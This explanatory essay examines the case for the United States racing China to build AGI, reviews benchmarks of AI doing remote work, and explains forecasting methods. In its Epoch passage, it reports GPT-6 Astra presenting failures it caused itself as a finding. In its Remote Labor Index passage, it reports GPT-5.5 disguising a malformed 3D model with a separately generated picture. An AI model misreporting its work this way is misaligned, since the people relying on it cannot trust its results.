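# Near-term AGI forecasts and the case for racing China to build it

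## The argument for racing, premise by premise

Many people in American AI companies and the US government believe the United States is in a race with China to build artificial general intelligence and has to win it. They argue that machines able to do most of the intellectual work people do are a few years away, that the first country to have them will be able to dominate the others, and that the United States should therefore build them as fast as it can. Some opponents doubt that the machines are so close, while others accept that forecast but still think hurrying is a mistake.

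Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the thinking work people do, at or above the level of a skilled person. A general remote worker is a more practical yardstick for much the same thing. It is an AI system that can do any computer job a company gives it, as a hired person would, without anyone having to rebuild the job around it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and compute is the computing power developers use to train and run their models.

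A country's lead is how far its AI is ahead of another's. One can measure it as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or as the gap in ability at one moment. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows even if the lead stays at three months.

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to build AGI or superintelligence before a rival does, and accepting added risk to do so. A country can compete hard in AI without racing in this sense, for instance by selling more chips abroad or getting its hospitals and army to use existing models.

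### "Situational Awareness"

The best-known statement of the case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays he put online that June. Aschenbrenner had researched long-run economic growth at Oxford before joining OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Axios warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection" but found the series a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other, which is much of what makes it interesting.

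He was also starting an investment firm focused on AGI, with money from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to his *About* page. By 2025 he controlled more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026 after bets with borrowed money went wrong. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). His large financial stake in his own forecast is a reason to check his numbers, though the gains and losses of a leveraged fund are very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

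The argument begins with the forecast, in Aschenbrenner's opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He bases this on extending past trends in compute and algorithms. He envisions a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, learns its way around like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, and can work alone for weeks to finish a project. His bar for AGI is a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He allows that robotics might take longer and that regulation or social choice could delay the use of AI in medicine and law. He also grants that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of training data.

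Automated AI researchers matter so much to him because they could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that once AI can do AI research, a developer could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers day and night, whereas a leading laboratory in 2024 had a few hundred. He thinks the biggest obstacle is the limited supply of chips they would have to share for experiments, so he estimates that research would go about ten times faster rather than a million times. He expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

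In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He judged Chinese laboratories to be behind in 2024, but saw a clear way for them to catch up, by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States can and by stealing American algorithms. He does not claim to know what the Chinese government intends, but argues that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, because the leaps in AI that alert the American government to the technology's importance will also alert the Chinese government.

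In the series, much of his case for a US lead is about safety. He argues that a two-month lead would force the United States to rush through the most dangerous stretch of development, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months in the middle, or move much of its compute to safety research, and still finish first. He finds a treaty in the early phase "fanciful", since a country that secretly broke it might gain a permanent advantage. He would offer China a deal later, once it was clear that the United States would win.

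*Parting Thoughts* concludes that "America must lead", which it takes to rule out a pause and to require a fast build-up of electricity and data centres on American soil. It also says that AI companies must guard their secrets far better than they do, that the dangers of superintelligence are real, and that "improvising won't cut it". These conclusions are in tension, because a government that believes mere months decide who dominates whom will find it very hard to give up six months.

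### The five premises

Without its particular dates, the argument comes to this:

1. **General remote workers are near.** Within a few years AI will be able to do any job that a person does at a computer.
2. **They will speed up AI research, so that a short lead becomes a large gap.** The country that has them first puts them to work on better AI, and pulls away from a follower who was only months behind.
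3. **The country ahead gains decisive power.** Its AI gives it what writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to impose its will on all others, including states with nuclear weapons.
4. **China is close behind and is trying to win.** Chinese developers are near enough to overtake, and the Chinese government wants AGI first.
5. **The gain from hurrying outweighs the added danger.** Going faster leaves less time to make AI systems safe and may frighten rivals into rash acts, but losing would be worse.

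Therefore the United States should accelerate.

The conclusion depends on every one of these premises. If general remote workers are thirty years off, for example, a year gained now through haste makes little difference, and there is time to see what China does. The forecast was criticized early for this reason. Within two months, Trent Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner had based his date on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

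If AI instead does not speed up AI research by much, a follower three months behind will have the same systems three months later, so the leader's advantage lasts only three months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "a couple years" would mean complete dominance, but his claim about "mere months" depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, his term for AI greatly accelerating AI research. If the United States is only months ahead, the argument for racing therefore depends on that acceleration.

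If the leading country gets rich and well armed but cannot impose its will on the others, it gains only the kind of advantage that countries have always competed for, which weakens the case for taking unusual risks. The claim about China requires that China be both trying to build AGI and close behind the United States. The United States has no reason to rush if China is close but pursuing something else, and it has plenty of time to be careful if China is trying hard but is five years behind.

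The earlier premises show only that winning is worth a lot. How much extra risk of disaster a country should accept for a better chance of winning is a separate question, and it is easy to overlook because people who accept those premises tend to treat the matter as settled.

Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A supporter of racing can fairly answer that 41%, or even 10%, is enough to justify racing when the alternative is life under a foreign power that nobody can resist. But by the same reasoning, a person who would race because of a 10% chance of Chinese domination has to take a 10% chance of losing control of AI just as seriously.

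### A comparison with another reconstruction

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the view they oppose. They define a country as racing when its AI policy is "primarily driven by the goal to speed up" its own development and so reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids anything that slows its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is technically feasible soon; controlling AGI while competitors lack it gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

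The lists overlap a good deal, but their differences are useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's assumption about a decisive advantage covers both the speed-up of research and the power that comes from being ahead, which the five premises treat separately. In their version, the speed-up is only a supporting argument. Separating the two is better because they require different kinds of evidence. Whether AI can speed up AI research depends on laboratories and chips, while whether a lead in AI lets one state subdue another depends on armies, factories and nuclear submarines, so being confident about one doesn't settle the other.

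They assume that national security depends on who wins. This is part of the gain weighed in the last of the five premises, not a separate premise. Their assumptions address whether the rival is racing, but not how far behind it is. They leave out the danger of hurrying because they intend to attack the argument on that basis.

They also put the racing view into a small table of payoffs. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Whatever the rival does, racing gives the higher payoff, 4 against 3 or 2 against 0. So both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why a person can regret the race and still want to take part. The last premise is hidden in the 4 for racing alone, which must already be discounted for the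 chance that the winner's own AI escapes its control. If that chance is large enough, the number falls below 3 and the table no longer describes a prisoner's dilemma.

### Accepting one part and rejecting another

For much of their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four assumptions, including the early date and the decisive advantage. They still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe and because cooperation could secure most of the benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also partly separated the forecast from the case for racing. He had written that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026, and that democracies should build it before authoritarian states do, but in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

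The reverse position is just as coherent. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away may still want the United States to push ahead of China in chips, drones and business software, for the usual commercial and military reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count this as racing to AGI, because a race needs a finish line and "there is no GDP race". Mark Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* similarly distinguishes a race against China for economic and military supremacy, which he says the United States must dominate, from a race towards superintelligence, which he describes as humanity against time. He warns that "conflating these races invites catastrophe."

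### The argument in government

American officials seldom distinguish them. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

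By September 2026 the language was starker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Jeronimo Gonzalez, in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026), took the remark as a sign of worry in Washington that Beijing may be catching up. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's call, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also thought that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

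In these remarks, the two men asserted that the technology is a prize and that the US and China are rivals for it, but neither gave a date for AGI or explained how a lead of some months turns into lasting power. Their vocabulary doesn't clarify their position either. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump has taken to calling the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", but in official use the phrase often seems to mean little more than advanced AI.

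Talk of winning the race does not rule out dialogue with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent announced that a new dialogue with China on superintelligence would go forward. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. In the same speech, he made clear that they would keep competing.

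## What a general remote worker is, and how close current AI comes

The case for racing starts from the claim that AI will soon be able to do any job a person does at a computer. Current models answer professional exam questions and write working software, so the claim already looks nearly true to some people. Others see the same models fail at office work that would take a person an afternoon, and conclude that such AI is far off. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as doing a job.

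### Tests, projects and jobs

An exam for tax advisers might ask how long an American must have lived in a home to sell it without paying tax on the profit (usually at least two of the five years before the sale). Anyone who answers enough of these questions correctly passes.

In a self-contained project, a client might ask an adviser which of two closing dates would be better for her taxes and hand over a folder of papers. This is harder than the exam, because the adviser has to find the right figures and write something the client can use. But the client has said what she wants, the folder contains everything the adviser needs, and the work ends on delivery.

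Holding the job takes even more. The adviser has to find out which papers are missing and get them, ask the colleague who handles the client's business whether it affects the sale, and remember next spring what went wrong this spring. She also has to catch her own errors before the client does and notice problems nobody asked her about.

Surge AI's benchmark *DAYJOB* (2026) mainly tests that last skill, using 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. In one case, a client named Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly worked out that on either date she would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a lot of money if the sale dragged on. Surge AI sells training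 data to AI developers and gains from showing what their models lack, but anyone can check this example against the tax rule.

A general remote worker has to meet the standard of the existing job. An employer willing to redesign the job around an AI can profit much sooner, by giving the AI the parts of the adviser's work that can be split into projects and keeping a person for the rest. This may be worth a great deal of money, but each AI then needs some of a person's time, which limits how many a company can run. Aschenbrenner's scenario of 100 million automated researchers doesn't include this limit.

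People who say AGI has arrived often mean something less demanding than a general remote worker. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, asked whether Anthropic's newest Claude model matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and answered "almost". He added that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Someone could accept all of this and still think general remote workers are years away.

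AI is quickly getting better at the mechanical part of office work, such as clicking through forms and moving files between programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on whole projects comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, hired 358 experienced freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240, including a few dozen from outside Upwork's categories or from elsewhere online.

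Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wanted an engagement ring remodelled in 3D with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. On average, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200.

The AI gets the brief and the files and works alone. Trained human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work meets this standard. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

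Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with the majority of three deciding each case. That figure is less reassuring when nearly all the work fails, because two evaluators who each passed one project in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. The descriptions of the failures are better evidence that the evaluators weren't too strict. Among failed projects, 45.6% were amateurish, 35.7% were incomplete (a video might stop partway through) and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some failed in several ways.

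In October 2025 the best agent, a Chinese-founded product called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects (6 out of 240). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's first reported score was slightly different. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, put it at 16.1% and said that American export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of every other model.

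So the best rate rose sixfold in under a year. The starting rate was based on only six successes, so if we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of such work, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from threefold to fourteenfold. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the testers also gave the agents much better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, had criticized the original set-up for holding the models back.

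| | First tests, 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review before delivery | None | A separate AI critic |

AI agents tend to judge their own work too leniently. The worker-critic loop addresses this by having a second agent review the first agent's project as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking them against the brief. The worker then revises, and the two continue until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results and that, with it, extra spending produced better work. The loop partly substitutes for an agent's ability to notice its own errors, and including it is fair because a company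 could use it too.

Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per attempt, three times that of the other models, because Anthropic charges more for each of its tokens, the units of text used for pricing. With only $50, it would have run out of money on too many projects. Some of its advantage over Opus 4.8 may still come from the larger budget, and the Center for AI Safety has not yet measured how scores change with spending. If every attempt used the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. This overstates the real cost, because many attempts finish under the limit and a sensible employer would assign the AI only the kinds of work it does well, although it leaves out the wages of whoever checks the results.

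Checking the work adds expense because AI does it badly. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens the AI's work and the professional's in the proper applications and judges whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, in line with the human evaluators. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people had passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people had passed. It still put the models in roughly the right order.

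The researchers think this happens because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. An architecture project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture rendered from it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed, untextured model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry, which an agent that is clumsy with 3D software won't do. The same weakness limits the critic in the worker-critic loop. It is also a reason to distrust high scores on any AI-graded benchmark of complicated work, particularly for the newest models.

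On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. This is surprising because the "time horizon" measure, on which some AGI forecasts rely, is based on the assumption that AI fails more often on longer tasks. Human hours are a poor guide to difficulty when the work is this varied. Models still can't do some things that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, but they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 60-hour animation can take that long because it has many fiddly details, even if no single step is especially hard. Within coding, where the tasks are more alike, AI does fail more often on longer ones.

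Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no model newer than Fable 5, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July, so the current rate is probably above 15.8%, by an unknown amount.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI looks far more capable on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical-equipment customer, and another is to compile an insurance report from two investigators' notes. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts then compare the AI's work with a human's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

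Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied on 74% of the tasks, and they suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 would do better. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4%. The models were from the same generation, so the gap must come from differences in the tasks and the grading.

The type of output probably accounts for most of the gap between the two benchmarks. GDPval tasks mostly end in text, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, sound, design and 3D modelling, partly because its evaluators must be able to judge the results in a web browser. For that reason it excludes back-end programming, which is among the things AI does best. It also excludes work that requires dealing with people, such as tutoring and customer service. Its 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The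 4% and the 74% therefore each describe only part of remote work.

How close current AI comes also depends on the quality of work required. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI's output on more than 3,000 tasks drawn from the labour market. Fortune reported that by late 2025 models reached a 7, or "minimally sufficient", on about 65% of tasks. At a 9, or "superior", the chance of success never exceeded 50%. A manager who needs a passable first draft and one who needs something to send to a client could reasonably disagree about whether the same model can do the work.

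Brand and Burnham's main objection to both benchmarks is again that they test projects rather than jobs. The AI gets one fixed set of instructions containing exactly the information it needs. It can't ask what the client meant, and it doesn't have to deal with company policies or half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham find this fairly realistic for freelancing, where projects come with little context anyway, but not for office work. Separately, about 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for an analysis of a period that was in the future when the expert wrote the task but has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

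A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, adds back some of the mess of real work. It sets tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law in file systems that contain duplicates and papers from unrelated cases. The tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. It is unclear how much the clutter lowered the score, because the professionals also revised the tasks with AI to make them harder for models, and Brand and Burnham thought the tools provided were awkward to use.

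They predict that near-perfect scores on such benchmarks would change these professions much as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They expect AI systems to serve "more as assistants for performing isolated tasks than drop-in replacements for entire jobs."

The closest thing to an update for the newest models is GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis in fields such as chip design, law, finance and AI research. The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out on 1 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, even though safety filters stopped them from attempting some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

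Kan and colleagues think GDPval's makers were wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few valuable fields. That view is sensible for an investor, and it has some force in the argument about racing, where a model that could do AI research but couldn't animate an advertisement would matter far more than one with the opposite abilities. But such a model wouldn't be a general remote worker, and progress on GDPx is weak evidence about whether one is near.

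### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has come closer to testing a job by trying AI on its own work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his regular tasks, and it failed them all. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data that looked fine at a glance, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied part of an article into a publishing site but failed on the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

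Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham chose 11 tasks from the organisation's regular work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models received its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

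Epoch graded the results against lists of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to AI only at 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

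The models also aren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the work, since the requirements they meet may be the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. It did most of the steps correctly, but the result was worthless. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but made a graphic too crowded to communicate much. In general, the models coped with coding and data analysis but did worse where the task called for judgement.

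The November round included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. None of the six models met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The reports have biases in both directions. Epoch is a small research organisation with exacting standards, and 11 tasks is a very small sample. The no-help rule is tougher than real working life, because a new employee who got one attempt and no comments from colleagues would often fail too. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing it was a reasonable way to keep the benchmark useful, but the average now leaves out work AI has already taken over. In the other direction, each task ends after one delivery, so the benchmark doesn't test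 whether a model would be any better at working for Epoch after six months there.

### What clients and employers have done so far

If AI could already replace remote workers, freelance marketplaces should be among the first places to show it. Clients can stop posting jobs as soon as they no longer need freelancers, whereas a company that wants to replace an employee has to dismiss somebody or wait for a resignation.

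The strongest study of this market is a June 2026 working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, starting almost two years before ChatGPT's release. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the categories of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings together also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who gets hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to be paying less for expertise in work where AI gives everyone a competent draft. This hurts skilled freelancers, but a 7% fall in demand is small compared with the fall a general remote worker would cause.

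The damage is worse for small contracts and entry-level work. A Chinese business article, 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, and that entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The whole market fell by 19.1% in the same period, so the decline wasn't limited to beginners' work, and these raw counts can't isolate the effect of AI.

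Larger projects have held up better, at least where they involve AI. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of postings on Upwork. They found that demand was shifting between services and that clients were combining skills in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than others in the same line of work and month, and that hourly AI contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The hourly rates on offer were only 1.5% higher, so clients were mostly buying more work per project.

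Both companies would like people to believe that AI creates freelance work, but the comparison can't show this, because clients with large, ambitious projects may be more likely to mention AI. Still, the pattern fits the benchmarks, with AI doing small jobs such as a $100 translation and people doing complicated projects, often with AI's help.

In ordinary jobs, AI is also taking over some of the work that people hand to one another. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. The answers are self-reported, and one task is much less than a whole job.

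The modest changes in employment are weak evidence that AI can't do the work, though sceptics cite them as proof. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists reasons why an occupation can survive after AI learns most of its tasks: customers may want a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may bring in so much new business that employment grows. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this message, but the reasoning is sound. The data are also old for this field. The Siddiq and Zhang study ends in March 2026 and the price figures in the Upwork study end in April, before Fable 5 raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index from 4.17% to 15.8%.

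### "Most jobs are out of reach" and "the rate rose sixfold"

Both statements are true, and people draw more from each of them than it supports.

The sceptical view is right about the present, because a company can't yet hire an AI the way it hires a person. In July the best model failed five projects out of six, even though it was given every file it needed and didn't have to deal with anyone. In November no model met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

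An AI's score can stay low for years and then climb quickly, because a task counts as done only when the AI gets all of it right. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the remaining progress will take a long time. If a task has ten requirements and an AI has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95%, it will meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and AI will meet the hard ones last. Still, a model whose work an employer always rejects may be fairly close in ability to one whose work the employer usually accepts. On Epoch's charting task, AI work has already gone from always rejected to usually accepted.

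The sixfold rise was fast and covered many kinds of work, but another rise of the same multiple would take the rate to 100%, so it can't keep multiplying this way. A gentler assumption is that the odds of success keep multiplying as they did between October and July, when they rose from about 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5. The rate would then pass 50% in the spring of 2027 and reach 90% around the end of that year. This projection uses only two data points, and some of the rise between them came from longer time limits and the AI critic, improvements that the testers can't make twice. The dates therefore deserve little weight, but it would be equally unwise to plan on the rate staying near 16%.

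Even a score of 90% would only measure performance on self-contained projects. It is harder to say whether models will gain the other skills a job needs at the same time, and there is little evidence either way. They might, if asking a colleague the right question or spotting Anna's deadline takes the same judgement as doing a project well. Learning over months could be a separate problem, because an employee improves with experience of a particular company, while a model that starts each task afresh can use only what somebody has written down for it. The benchmarks described here measure hours or days of work, so a model could do very well on all of them and still perform poorly in the second month of a job.

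## How forecasters arrive at dates for AGI

A forecaster needs a trend and a threshold to turn benchmark scores into a date for AGI. The trend is how fast AI is improving, which people can measure at least roughly. The threshold is how much AI must improve before it can do the job of a general remote worker. Nobody has measured this because no such AI has been built. Two forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore give dates years apart if they assume different thresholds.

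### Counting effective compute

Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolates effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the developer's effective compute grows tenfold. He measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three.

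In *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that developers had been increasing the computing power behind their leading models by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms added about another half. Continuing both trends for the four years from 2023 to 2027 gives

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 orders of magnitude,

or 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. His own best guess is about five orders of magnitude (100,000 times), because he thought spending on data centres might outrun the old trend. His full range is three to six. The step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 had taken roughly 4.5 to 6, so he expected another jump of about that size.

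This sum excludes gains from tools and agent software, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". They come from changes such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, giving it a web browser, and having it plan and check its work. He cites tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which the basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training and better software raised the figure to nearly 40%. He doesn't convert these gains into effective compute, but his forecast relies heavily on them because his drop-in remote worker has to work alone for weeks. In 2024 he estimated that models could make good use of only a few minutes' worth of thinking.

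The sum gives an amount of effective compute but doesn't show what a model trained with that much could do. To estimate that, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasons that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. Kannegieter objected that models and children are good at such different things that one scale can't measure both. A model could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, and then recommend glue to thicken pizza sauce.

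Aschenbrenner has good evidence that more effective compute keeps making models better, including a steady rise in GPT-4's coding performance over a millionfold increase in compute. But he has no comparable evidence about how much effective compute a model would need to do a remote worker's job. Someone could accept all his trends and still think it would take eight orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 instead of five. At one order of magnitude a year, that would delay the date by three years.

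He has a separate argument for expecting AGI this decade if it is coming at all. Because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over years. He expects effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, partly because companies will go from spending millions of dollars on a data centre to spending hundreds of billions. They can't repeat that increase, because the economy isn't large enough to fund it. He therefore puts a large share of the probability on the 2020s, and thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it "might be a long way out". The argument is reasonable, and it implies that a forecaster whose date slips from 2027 to 2033 shouldn't assume the delay will be only six years.

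### METR's time horizons

METR measures what models can do instead of what goes into them. It describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

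P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k).

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. H is the agent's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When the AI succeeds at one, it is usually several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

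In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using an improved set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and about 131 days for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results and adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about one human working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

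If the doubling time d stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the horizon today. Take H0 as 40 hours. A one-month task is about 160 hours, four times as long, so the horizon has to double twice. That takes eight months if d is four months and 14 months if d is seven.

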